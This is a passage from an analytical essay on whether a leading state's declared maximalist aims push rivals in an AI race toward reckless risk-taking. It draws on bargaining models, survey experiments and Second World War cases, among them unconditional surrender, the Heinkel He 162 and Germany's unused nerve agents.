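Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. When the two were level and a player's own last move had been Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move had been Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). If competitors in real races behave the same way, one side's recklessness could spread to the other whatever either had said about its aims.

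The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (a coefficient of −0.296, *p* = 0.048). When the analysis left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The effect also varied with the previous moves. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates imply that a lead slightly increased the odds of the player choosing Unsafe again. Since players' positions resulted from their own earlier choices, these figures cannot show that being behind caused anyone to take risks.

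The experiment bears even less directly on the claim about war aims. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no shared disaster. Losing meant only missing out on the 100-point prize, so players had no other reason to fear an opponent's victory. Testing the claim would require a game in which the winner can take something from the loser and some players learn beforehand that the winner intends to do so.

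## When a rival believes a stated aim

A real government has to estimate what its rival would do after winning, and it has good reasons to leave declared aims out of that estimate. A leader may talk of crushing a rival to please voters, get a programme funded, or open a negotiation with a demand that aides expect to lower later. If leaders with limited aims talk this way as readily as leaders who mean it, the rival cannot tell from the talk which kind it faces.

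A statement can still carry information. Sometimes it reveals what leaders intend, because they can be candid, especially when they are speaking to their own supporters and thinking little about the enemy.

A stated aim can also make retreat unpopular at home. Many experiments have found that citizens disapprove of a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, a penalty that political scientists call an *audience cost*. The evidence is weaker for promises of peace. Takei (2025) reports in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* that an experiment published in 2015 found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, but a 2023 replication did not find this disapproval. If that pattern holds, voters disapprove more strongly when a leader abandons a vow of supremacy than when a leader abandons a vow of restraint.

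A declared aim also influences what officials do and how the government spends money. Ministries plan for it, laboratories cite it when they apply for money, and officials who object may lose influence. Even if the leader was only posturing, the bureaucracy may begin to carry the aim out. The rival can watch the contracts and appointments, which are harder to fake than speeches, but it could have done so without the declaration. A declaration may therefore change a great deal inside the speaker's government, while the rival learns little from it that it would not have found out anyway.

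### Whether aims predict how winners behave

A rival has reason to pay attention to a stated aim only if aims affect what the winner does. In war, peace terms might instead depend on who was winning and how much more fighting each side could tolerate. Werner (1998) tested both explanations on wars between 1816 and 1980 in *Negotiating the Terms of Settlement*. She used ordered logit, a statistical method for outcomes that fall into ranked categories, such as lenient, moderate and harsh terms.

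The results generally supported both. Belligerents used whatever leverage they had to demand as much and concede as little as possible. Their original aims affected that leverage by making it politically riskier to continue the war past a certain point. For example, a government that went to war for a province may struggle to justify fighting on once it holds the province, while a government that seeks total victory has no such stopping point. Regime type did not affect the terms, so a losing state could not count on milder treatment from a democracy.

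These results give a rival some reason to care about aims, but they concern wars in which continuing to fight required heavy sacrifices. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its terms with little sacrifice, so the political constraint Werner found might have little effect.

Her research also suggests that governments sometimes limit their demands, partly to keep other states from joining a war. Emory University's newspaper, Emory Report, describes her finding that the losers of multilateral wars tend to receive harsher punishment. She argues that governments lose this reason for restraint once every potential participant is fighting. A government might therefore declare a limited aim to reassure bystanders and drop it when they no longer matter.

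### What a large demand reveals

Fearon's result that cheap talk changes nothing depends on the state that hears the announcement making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If that state knew exactly how resolved the speaker was, it would offer just enough to make peace as good as war for the speaker, so even a resolved speaker would gain nothing by being believed.

Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, showed that a costless demand can be informative under two conditions. Both sides must share in the benefits of avoiding war, so that a compromise is worth having, and a larger demand must be less likely to succeed, even when the other side believes the threat behind it.

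Trager's historical example is the crisis of 1859, when Piedmont-Sardinia was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces and Austria mobilised. Other powers suggested that Austria pull its troops back while Piedmont demobilised. In private, the Austrians insisted that Piedmont demobilise first. The British ambassador concluded that he had "not the smallest hope" of a compromise. Trager thinks the ambassador probably reasoned that Austria had given up a deal Piedmont was much more likely to accept, so it must be willing to fight for the larger demand.

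In the model, the speaker demands a concession, the target chooses a small, medium or large one, and the speaker accepts it or goes to war. Each side is unsure how resolved the other is. Suppose the three concessions are worth 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to a speaker that would accept any of them. The speaker thinks there is a 20% chance that the target would make the large concession and a 40% chance that it would go no further than the medium one. If the speaker demands the medium concession, it has a 60% chance of getting it and otherwise settles for the small one, for an average of 0.52. If it demands the large concession, a target that will not meet the full demand sees no point in offering the medium one. The speaker then has a 20% chance of getting the large concession and otherwise gets the small one, for an average of 0.48.

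This speaker does better by admitting that it would accept the medium concession. Only a speaker that would rather fight than accept the medium concession demands the large one, so the target can be certain that a large demand is sincere. This no longer holds if the target seems likely to make the large concession. If there is a 50% chance that it would do so and a 30% chance that it would stop at the medium one, the speaker's average payoff is 0.60 from the large demand and 0.56 from the medium one. Speakers that would accept the medium concession then bluff by demanding the large one, and the target learns much less from the demand.

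Trager's chapter *The Scope of Demands*, a fuller version of the argument, adds that a militarily stronger speaker is more willing to bluff with the highest demand. It also describes how communication can collapse as the target becomes more convinced that the speaker will settle for nothing less than the large concession. The target becomes less willing to answer moderate demands with moderate concessions, so speakers stop making moderate demands, and the probability of war rises sharply in Trager's simulation. A rival's growing suspicion may therefore remove the other side's reason to sound moderate.

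The model only partly fits an AI race. A demand gives the target something to concede, but a vow of permanent dominance in AI may not. By making the vow, the speaker gives up a compromise, such as an agreement on testing, only if one was available. The target also learns how hard the speaker will fight for a large concession, but not how the speaker would treat the target after winning.

### Why Finland refused a limited demand

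Threatened states also refuse demands that fall well short of their destruction. Sechser's main example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack. He asked for a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, anchorage rights in Finnish ports and several islands, and he softened his terms at times during the talks. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

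In Sechser's model, a coercer demands a share of something worth 1 that the target already owns, and the target complies or fights. The target may be tough or weak, and a tough target loses less by fighting. Suppose the coercer would win a war with probability 0.6. Whatever the outcome, fighting would lose the coercer 0.1, a tough target 0.15 and a weak target 0.3. To avoid war, a tough target will give up as much as 0.75 and a weak one as much as 0.9. The coercer can safely demand 0.75 or gamble on 0.9, and it gambles if it thinks there is less than a 37.5% chance that the target is tough.

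A weaker coercer is more careful. Suppose it would win with probability 0.5, lose 0.2 by fighting, and inflict a loss of only 0.1 on a tougher rival or 0.2 on a weaker one. It then risks a larger demand only when the chance of facing the tougher rival, which would refuse, is below 25%. Strong states lose less from a refusal, so they ask for more and risk failure more often.

Fear of later demands makes refusal even more likely. A weak target that gives in reveals its weakness and will face a large demand next time, while one that fights can appear tough. If the players value a possible second dispute half as much as the first, a weak target facing the stronger coercer will give up no more than 0.825 in the first round. If they value it as much as the first, the limit is 0.75, the same as for a tough target. A declared maximalist aim would have this effect because it makes further demands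 seem more likely. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argued that a coercer could overcome such resistance with side payments or smaller demands, but that powerful states tend to underestimate how much they need to offer.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) offer a simpler explanation in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They think a target refuses because it expects intolerable demands whether or not it gives in. The two explanations predict different behaviour in an AI race. A laggard that wanted to look tough would have to make its defiance visible, whereas one that expected the same treatment either way could cut corners in secret.

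Finland also shows that a state can fear a maximalist aim that its enemy has not declared. In the 2022 newspaper article *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, Sechser writes that Stalin invaded to take territory and to replace Finland's democratic government with a puppet Communist regime. The Finns were right to distrust Stalin's limited demands if he already intended this during the talks, but if he decided on it only when the talks failed, their refusal helped to bring about what they feared.

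### Threats are easier to believe than promises

An aggressive state gains by promising restraint, since the promise may persuade its rival to lower its guard. A moderate state usually gains less by sounding extreme, because it may frighten a rival it does not want to fight. A rival should therefore give more weight to an extreme statement than to a reassuring one.

The size of the difference depends on how often moderate leaders announce maximalist aims they don't hold. Suppose a laggard thinks there is a 30% chance that the leading state has maximalist aims. Maximalist governments announce such aims 40% of the time, moderate governments do so 10% of the time, and both otherwise promise restraint. The table shows what the laggard should conclude from each kind of statement, and the risk of disaster it would tolerate if, as in the earlier illustration, cutting corners raised its chance of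 winning from 20% to 50%.

| What the laggard hears | Chance that the leader is maximalist | Largest tolerable risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 15% |
| A promise of restraint | 22% | 13% |
| An extreme statement | 63% | 28% |
| An extreme statement, if moderate governments make them 30% of the time | 36% | 18% |

With these figures, an extreme statement shifts the laggard's beliefs about four times as much as a promise does. The difference almost disappears if moderate governments often make extreme statements too. The aims of a country whose politicians compete to sound tough on a rival are therefore hard to judge, and the rival has less reason to be alarmed by any one speech.

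After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States made a limited demand that concealed a larger intention. George W. Bush's administration told the Taliban to hand over Osama bin Laden and other terrorists or "share in their fate". In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the demand insincere because the Taliban were never going to escape attack. Bush later explained that exposing their defiance would strengthen the justification for a strike.

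The dispute with North Korea in 2017 and 2018 fits the asymmetry less well. Donald Trump described the United States as "locked and loaded", while two cabinet members wrote that it had no interest in regime change. A North Korean official said he could not understand how they could contradict the president so clearly. In May 2018 John Bolton, the national security adviser, spoke of a "Libya model" for North Korea. North Korean state media replied that the United States had "coaxed" Libya into disarming and then swallowed it up by force. Kim Jong-un still met Trump in Singapore in June.

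Threats were part of the American policy of "maximum pressure", so the US government had something to gain from sounding extreme even if it had no plan to overthrow Kim. North Korea took Bolton's remark seriously enough to answer it, but it had tested a thermonuclear device eight months earlier. Its argument also rested on what had happened to Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up his weapons programmes in 2003 and fell in 2011 after the United States and Britain intervened. Bolton's remark seems to have confirmed a fear that Gaddafi's fall had already justified, and it is hard to identify a decision that the remark changed.

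### Experiments on promises of restraint

Survey experiments can hold a crisis constant and vary one fact about the rival. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened "active measures" if the United States refused, and its leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations. Respondents then advised the American government on how to answer.

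The experiment randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and what respondents read about China's record. Some read that China had kept a territorial agreement with Vietnam for five years, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more concessions.

A record of restraint raised trust in China's promise by 0.34 points on a five-point scale and left belief in its threat unchanged. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Chinese military superiority raised belief in the threat by 0.40 points and lowered trust in the promise by 0.18. On balance, it made respondents more willing to give in, though their lower trust that a stronger China would stop at the islands partly offset this effect. China's record alone accounted for less than 2% of the variation in willingness to resist.

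Takei objected that respondents who read about a broken agreement had also read about more aggressive behaviour, so either might have caused their distrust. In May 2024 he asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan was announcing a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Every version described the same build-up, but half of the respondents also read that it departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

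Mentioning the earlier commitment lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale and cut the share of respondents who thought they would be likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by 0.16 points, and the share fell by a statistically insignificant 5 percentage points. Results were weaker when Takei asked about trust in each government and its citizens, support for the policy change and willingness to cooperate. Only three of those eight comparisons showed a significant negative effect, and none showed a larger effect for China than for Japan.

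People thus seem to hold broken promises against a rival more than against an ally, at least when judging the next promise. Takei notes that this does not show that the prospect of losing credibility makes a promise more believable in the first place.

Neither experiment tested a maximalist declaration. Cebul and colleagues gave every respondent the same words from the Chinese leader and varied only China's strength and record. Both samples were ordinary Americans. Cebul and colleagues expect policymakers to respond in the same direction, perhaps more strongly because they are more used to thinking several moves ahead. Chinese officials judging American promises might respond differently.

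### The assurance dilemma

Pauly told the podcast Trending Globally that American threats work only about a third of the time. He explains that a target considers both whether it will suffer if it refuses and whether it will suffer even if it complies. He describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to make its threats convincing also make it harder to believe that it will hold back.

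Pauly identifies several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies and the coercer is sincere. A coercer may attach several demands to the same punishment. In the 1970s and 1980s, South African leaders believed that giving up their nuclear programme would bring no relief from sanctions, because their opponents also wanted an end to apartheid. A coercer may also be unable to restrain allies or legislators who want to punish the target anyway. Finally, the target may fear that complying will expose secrets and invite new demands. Gaddafi had this worry in 2003, and American and British officials eased it by privately showing him how much they already knew about his weapons programmes. An AI agreement with inspections could cause the same worry, since a laggard that proved its compliance might also reveal how far behind it was.

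Japan in 1941 is Pauly's clearest example of a target that took a desperate risk. Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer. On 28 August the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions, and on 3 September Franklin Roosevelt answered with two more conditions. After talks resumed in November, Roosevelt added ten more demands on the 26th. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. Pauly cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that these leaders saw an attack on the United States as a desperate operation on a patient who would otherwise die.

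Japan's leaders reached this conclusion from the United States' growing list of demands, although it had not announced that it meant to overthrow them. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by a fanatical and militaristic government, and Japan's own conquests had brought on the embargo. But the case still supports the idea that a state may gamble when it sees no tolerable way to comply.

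Rivals sometimes believe a promise. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Pauly cites research in Soviet archives showing that Khrushchev was preparing to accept this offer before he learned that the United States would also withdraw its missiles from Turkey. Pauly concludes, with a minority of scholars, that the pledge mattered more than the missile trade. Cebul and colleagues suggest that such promises were easier to believe in the Cold War because each superpower could destroy the other, so neither could easily exploit a concession. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would remove that protection and make the same promise less credible.

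### When distrust explains both the aim and the resistance

Historical cases are hard to interpret because governments do not choose their war aims at random. Reiter argues that states pursue absolute victory when they expect the enemy to break any lesser settlement. If he is right, such aims will be most common where distrust is already deepest. Alex Weisiger, another political scientist, argues in *Logics of War* (2013) that a state that is losing power may attack while it still can, and that its victim may take the attack as proof that the attacker is aggressive by nature. The victim then sees no point in negotiating and fights for total victory.

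If the rival is just as distrustful, the resulting bias can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 rivalries, half involve deep distrust and half involve mild distrust. Where distrust is deep, states declare maximalist aims in 80% of cases and their rivals take desperate risks in 60%. Where it is mild, both figures are 10%. Within each group, the declaration has no effect on the rival. Even so, rivals take desperate risks in 54% of the cases with a maximalist declaration and in only 19% of the cases without one.

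The bias can also run the other way. In Sechser's model, coercers demand less from targets that they expect will fight. If governments choose their declared aims with the same care, they will moderate those aims when facing the most reckless rivals and state them freely when facing timid ones. Extreme aims would then seem harmless in the historical record even if they made rivals more reckless.

A change of aim within a single conflict, such as the American change in Korea in 1950, gives better evidence because the two governments and much of their earlier distrust stay the same. The evidence is still imperfect, because states often widen their aims when they are winning, and a losing rival has other reasons to take risks. Cases where a state narrows its aims are also hard to interpret. As Pauly points out, if a state drops a demand for regime change and the target then complies, the target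 may have come to trust the state, or may only have found the smaller demand easier to accept.

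## The demand for unconditional surrender, 1943 to 1945

In January 1943 the United States and Britain began demanding that Germany, Italy and Japan surrender unconditionally. Italy surrendered within eight months. Germany fought until Allied armies had overrun most of the country, and Japan surrendered after an argument over its emperor. Germany rushed a jet fighter that was dangerous to fly into production, but never used its large stocks of nerve agent.

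### What the Allies demanded at Casablanca

Franklin Roosevelt announced the demand on 24 January 1943, at a press conference with Winston Churchill in Casablanca, Morocco. According to the State Department's *Transcript of Press Conference*, he told reporters that peace could come only through the total elimination of German and Japanese war power, which meant unconditional surrender. He added that this "does not mean the destruction of the population" of Germany, Italy or Japan, but that it did mean destroying philosophies based on conquest.

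The demand was therefore maximalist towards governments, threatening the regimes and their armies, but much less so towards their peoples. The Allies promised that the populations would survive, but left open where the borders would run, how long an occupation would last, what would happen to industry and who would stand trial. *Unconditional Surrender Of Axis* (1943), a New Zealand Press Association report, carried both the demand and the reassurance, so anyone in Berlin who followed the foreign press could learn of both.

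Roosevelt had planned the phrase "unconditional surrender", though he later gave the impression that it had popped into his head. The State Department's *President Roosevelt's Press Conference Notes* reproduces the notes he dated 22 January, which already contain the phrase. They revise a draft that he and Churchill had corrected together. On 18 January, Churchill had suggested a press statement with those words, according to *Casablanca Conference*, an official American account.

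According to the same account, Roosevelt was especially impressed by the good effect the phrase would have on the Russians, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. The Allies also remembered 1918, when Germany obtained an armistice before enemy armies had reached its heartland and many Germans came to believe that their army had never lost. Dialog International's *Ian Kershaw's The End*, a review of a history of Germany's last months in the war, gives the wish to avoid a repeat as a motive for the demand. Deep distrust thus helped produce the demand, and it could have led the Germans to resist fiercely even if the Allies had never made one.

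### German propaganda and the Morgenthau Plan

Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, told Germans that the demand for unconditional surrender proved the Allies wanted to destroy the whole nation. Roosevelt tried to counter this on Christmas Eve 1943 by saying that the Allies had no intention of enslaving the German people. But in the spring of 1944, he refused when his military chiefs asked him to explain the demand in milder terms before the landings in France.

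Goebbels got better propaganda material in September 1944. Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, had drawn up a plan to divide Germany and dismantle its heavy industry. On 15 September, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short version in Quebec, under which Germany would become a country "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character". American newspapers revealed the plan about a week later. The Nazi press described it as a Jewish plot to starve and enslave Germany. Roosevelt soon backed away from it, but Thomas Dewey, his opponent in that autumn's presidential election, said the plan had been worth ten fresh divisions to the German army.

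Dewey was looking for votes, and the dates don't fit his claim well. The Allied advance had begun to stall early in September, as the armies outran their supplies, and the airborne attack at Arnhem was already failing when the story broke.

Churchill thought detailed terms would frighten Germans more than the bare demand for unconditional surrender did. HistoryNet quotes him explaining that the Allies' actual conditions "looked so terrible when set forth on paper" that publishing them would only have stimulated resistance. Goebbels's eagerness to use the Morgenthau Plan is consistent with this. If Churchill was right, what a rival believes about its fate depends heavily on how specific the declaration is. An announced aim of "victory" would then alarm a rival less than a published plan for what happens after victory.

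### Whether the demand prolonged the war

Critics who say the demand prolonged the war usually point to its effect on German officers. In *Unconditional Surrender* (1961), the historian Anne Armstrong argued that it weakened the opposition to Hitler, because a general who wanted to remove him could not promise his colleagues better terms. If Germany would be treated the same with or without Hitler, an officer had less reason to risk his life in a coup.

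The conspirators sought assurances from the Allies and got none, but they still tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, a year and a half after Casablanca. The demand may have kept waverers from joining them. After that, the plot's failure probably mattered more than the demand because, according to the Washington Independent Review of Books' *The End*, it ended any possibility that the army, the only institution able to topple Hitler, would do so.

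According to HistoryNet's review of Ian Kershaw's *The End* (2011), the historian considers the demand a factor in Germany's refusal to surrender, but a less important one than many have argued. The National's review, also titled *The End*, describes him as stressing the people who carried out Hitler's orders. He also doubts that propaganda explains much, since by 1945 Goebbels was convincing only the very young and the wilfully gullible. In *Why the Nazis didn't surrender*, an interview with Laurence Rees, Kershaw compares the period with 1918. By the end of the First World War, food supplies had failed, the navy had mutinied and the officer corps was abandoning the regime. In 1944 and 1945, food still reached people, if imperfectly, and the regime punished the slightest sign of dissent.

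The Nazi leaders probably learned little from the demand. In March 1943 Goebbels wrote in his diary that the regime was in so deep on the Jewish question that it had no way out, and he welcomed this because people who have burned their bridges fight harder. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that Hitler confused his own fate with that of the German people (trial transcript, Harvard Law School Library). A ruler in that position has good reason to gamble for resurrection. But the Nazi leaders were there because of their own crimes, whatever Roosevelt said. The first link fails in their case because they had already assumed the worst.

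Ordinary soldiers had different reasons to keep fighting. The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who studied German prisoners of war, concluded in 1948 that loyalty to close comrades had held units together more than political conviction. Speer thought hope mattered too. He visited about forty divisions from summer 1944 onwards and found soldiers waiting for a miracle weapon that would guarantee victory.

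The way the German army surrendered is perhaps the best evidence of what its soldiers feared. In April 1945 more than 300,000 Germans surrendered to the Americans in the Ruhr, while many units in the east fought on to escape to the west. The demand for unconditional surrender doesn't explain this difference, because the Soviet Union had endorsed it too. The soldiers responded to how they expected each army to treat them, which they judged from Soviet reprisals and from what they knew of German conduct in the Soviet Union. Men who expected a worse fate accepted more danger to avoid it, which supports the second and third links. But the evidence weakens the case for the first link, because the declaration did not determine what they expected.

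### The People's Fighter

Germany deployed unsafe weapons late in the war. The clearest example is the Heinkel He 162, a small jet fighter that the air ministry called the *Volksjäger*, or People's Fighter. On 8 September 1944 the ministry asked manufacturers for a cheap, largely wooden single-engine jet that semi-skilled and forced labourers could assemble. It gave them ten days to submit designs and wanted mass production to begin by 1 January. Some officials hoped that student glider pilots could fly the aircraft in combat. The ministry chose Heinkel's design on 25 September, and the first prototype flew on 6 December, 89 days after the request.

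On the first flight, the glue on a landing-gear door failed at 840 km/h, and the pilot, Gotthold Peter, had to land. Bombing had disrupted supplies of the adhesive that German firms normally used for aircraft plywood, and the acidic replacement attacked the wood. Peter took off again on 10 December to show the aircraft to officials. An aileron came away from the wing, the jet broke up, and Peter died. HistoryNet attributes the crash to the glue in the wings, but investigators found both defective bonding and a wing structure that needed strengthening.

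The programme barely paused, and the second prototype flew on 22 December without the redesigned wing, under a speed limit of 500 km/h. It had serious stability problems. A better wing shape would have cured them, but the schedule left no time for a major change, so engineers added ballast and made other small adjustments. According to the RAF Museum's *Heinkel He 162A-2 VN679*, the speed of design and deployment caused structural defects that led to several crashes. Fewer than 150 of the jets reached German airfields, and most of those never flew because of shortages of parts, fuel and pilots.

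This was plainly cutting corners, and it supports the fourth link because a desperate government turned to a weapon it had not made safe. It is harder to say what had made the government desperate. The ministry issued its request more than nineteen months after the demand for unconditional surrender and about two weeks before the Morgenthau Plan leaked.

The air war had changed more recently. Early in 1944, American long-range fighters began to sweep ahead of the bombers and attack German aircraft before they could form up. Germany lost hundreds of pilots within weeks, faster than it could train new ones. By summer its air force could do little against the landings in France and was running short of fuel. Ingenium's *Heinkel He 162A-1 Volksjäger* describes the jet as a last attempt to avoid defeat.

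The dispute inside the air force was also practical. Adolf Galland, who was in charge of fighters, wanted more of the larger Messerschmitt Me 262. Supporters of a throwaway fighter replied that the Me 262's engines and landing gear were so unreliable that any extra aircraft would sit on the ground waiting for parts. Hermann Göring and Speer backed the cheap design and got their way. The prospect of ruin after defeat may have made all of them less willing to consider surrender, but military collapse explains the haste and its timing far better than the demand for unconditional surrender does.

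The He 162 also differs from the AI case because it endangered the pilots and forced labourers, not the men who ordered it. The same was true of the Bachem Natter, a rocket interceptor whose test pilot died on its first manned vertical launch in March 1945. In most of the race models, a disaster ruins the side that causes it, so a government's willingness to risk its test pilots' lives is a poor guide to the risks it would accept if its leaders shared them.

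### Why Germany did not use its nerve agents

Poison gas resembles the race models more closely, because using it could have brought catastrophe on German cities. According to *History of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a chapter in an American military medical textbook, Germany made about 78,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, including about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent unknown to the Allies. The chapter says Germany made only about 1,000 pounds of sarin, a more toxic nerve agent, while *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* gives 60 tons. The United States made about 146,000 tons of chemical agents, mostly mustard gas and other First World War types.

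On 15 May 1943, less than four months after Casablanca, Hitler discussed using gas. Otto Ambros, a chemist and senior manager at IG Farben, described the meeting at his trial after the war. In the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, he recalls explaining that countries with plenty of ethylene could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had reason to think that tabun was known abroad, and that other countries could soon make it in much larger quantities.

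Ambros was wrong, and may have been lying. The chemist Frank Dinan, interviewed for HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. Dinan adds that the German patent was secret, which Ambros must have known. If Dinan is right, Hitler held back partly because a subordinate misinformed him about what his enemies could do. Ambros testified that Hitler did not want to use gas, although some people around him did.

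Those people tried again as defeat approached. In the Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, a record of the main Nuremberg trial, Speer named Goebbels, Robert Ley, who ran the Nazi labour organisation, and Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, as the men who wanted gas warfare. He said the soldiers thought it insane because the Allies controlled the air and the result would be catastrophic for unprotected German cities. By his account, he asked Hitler to stop gas production in October 1944, but Hitler insisted that it continue. Speer then cut off the supply of ingredients, and production ended by January 1945.

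Speer was on trial for his life and had good reason to exaggerate his own part. His claim that no soldier favoured gas also conflicts with a History.com article, *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, which says senior officers pressed Hitler to use sarin from early in the war.

Germany's restraint has several other explanations. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, and that early victories and a shortage of raw materials then led Germany to give gas lower priority. According to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*, Göring told interrogators that the army depended on horses, which Allied gas would have crippled. Some historians also trace Hitler's reluctance to his experience of gas in the First World War.

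Fear of retaliation is the explanation best supported by what other countries did. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia, and Japan had reportedly used it in China, in both cases against troops with little or no protection. Neither used gas against the Americans or the British, who could retaliate with gas of their own. German leaders had no moral objection to gas, which they were using to murder millions of people in the camps. Churchill publicly warned in 1942 that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on a vast scale against military targets across Germany, and Roosevelt made a similar threat in June 1943. Unlike the demand for surrender, these threats gave Germany something to gain by restraint, because it could avoid gas attacks by not using gas itself.

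The threshold formula from the earlier illustration shows how strong such a deterrent can be. Suppose gas would have raised Germany's chance of avoiding defeat from 2% to 4%. A government with an enmity of 0.95 would then accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 22%, and one that considered defeat as bad as the catastrophe would accept up to 50%. German officers thought retaliation was close to certain, so their refusal to use gas is compatible with the third link, from a greater expected loss to a greater tolerance for risk. Their refusal shows that intense fear of defeat is not enough to make a government gamble when disaster is nearly certain and the gamble offers little hope.

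An untested AI system would lack part of this protection. No enemy would be ready to make sure the disaster happened, and officials could more easily persuade themselves that the danger was small.

The argument over gas also divided people roughly by what they expected after the war. Goebbels, Ley and Bormann, who favored using it, had almost no future in a defeated Germany. Speer said his decisive reason for opposing it was that the victors would blame the German people for new crimes. If his account is even partly true, the men most threatened by defeat were the most willing to take the risk, which fits the third link, but they needed help from others who had more to lose. That weakens the fourth link, because a frightened leadership may want to deploy a dangerous weapon and still fail to do so.

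### Italy and Japan under the same formula

At Casablanca, Churchill first considered excluding Italy from the demand, hoping that milder treatment would encourage a collapse there. His cabinet disagreed because it worried about the reaction in Turkey and the Balkans and thought the prospect of harsh treatment would do more to break Italian morale. The State Department's *Roosevelt Papers* records that the cabinet's telegram arrived on 21 January and that Churchill added the word "Italy" to the draft by hand.

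On 25 July 1943, after the Allies had landed in Sicily, King Victor Emmanuel dismissed Benito Mussolini and had him arrested. The new government under Marshal Pietro Badoglio signed an armistice on 3 September. The Allies kept the language of unconditional surrender in the fuller terms that Badoglio signed later that month, but they let him and the king stay in office. Italy declared war on Germany in October.

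Mussolini had as much to fear from defeat as any ruler, but others in Rome could remove him and hope for a future under the Allies. Italy's surrender weakens the third link, at least where it treats a state as a single player. A threat to a ruler may lead a country to take greater risks, or it may lead the people around the ruler to remove him. Germany had no equivalent of Italy's king, and after July 1944 it had no army leadership willing to try again to remove Hitler.

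Japan took more extreme military risks than either. In October 1944 its navy began to organise suicide attacks by aircraft in the Philippines. It added human torpedoes in November and a piloted rocket bomb that could not land in March 1945. The first of these attacks came almost two years after Casablanca and nine months before the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July 1945 set out the terms for Japan. As with the German jet, the timing suggests a military cause. Japan had lost hundreds of carrier aircraft and their crews in the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, and conventional attacks on American ships were achieving little. The Potsdam terms came too late to have caused this desperation, though the Casablanca demand may have added to it.

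The Potsdam Declaration was also more moderate than the original formula. It called for the unconditional surrender of the Japanese armed forces, promised that the Allies would not enslave the Japanese or destroy them as a nation, and said the occupation would end once Japan had a peaceful government of its own choosing. An earlier American draft had allowed for a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty, but the final version left this out and did not mention the emperor.

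The emperor's status then became the main obstacle to surrender. On 10 August the Japanese government offered to accept the declaration on the understanding that it did not affect his prerogatives as sovereign. The American reply placed him under the authority of the Allied commander and left Japan's eventual form of government to its people. Emperor Hirohito decided that these terms were acceptable, and the government accepted them on 14 August.

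These exchanges support the second link, because the Japanese leaders' view of defeat depended heavily on the fate of the throne. They are also some of the best evidence that even a vague assurance can help to end a war. The assurance's separate effect is hard to measure, because within the preceding week the United States had dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had entered the war. Until the emperor intervened, the army's leaders had also insisted on no occupation, or at most a limited one, and on Japanese control of both disarmament and war crimes trials. An earlier promise to keep the emperor might have strengthened the ministers who wanted peace, but it would not have met the army's other demands.

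## Safety in the first atomic bomb programmes, 1942 to 1949

The United States built the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in a race with Germany, which by the end of 1942 had given up on building a bomb in time for the war. The Soviet Union then raced to match the United States. Neither the Americans nor the Soviets fully understood the technology they were handling. The American physicists checked the worst danger they could think of before going ahead. The managers of the first Soviet plutonium works exposed thousands of people to dangerous doses of radiation.

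### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of the atomic bomb, which gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of the group, Edward Teller, wanted to use the heat of such a bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He asked what the heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If nitrogen nuclei fused and heated the air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way.

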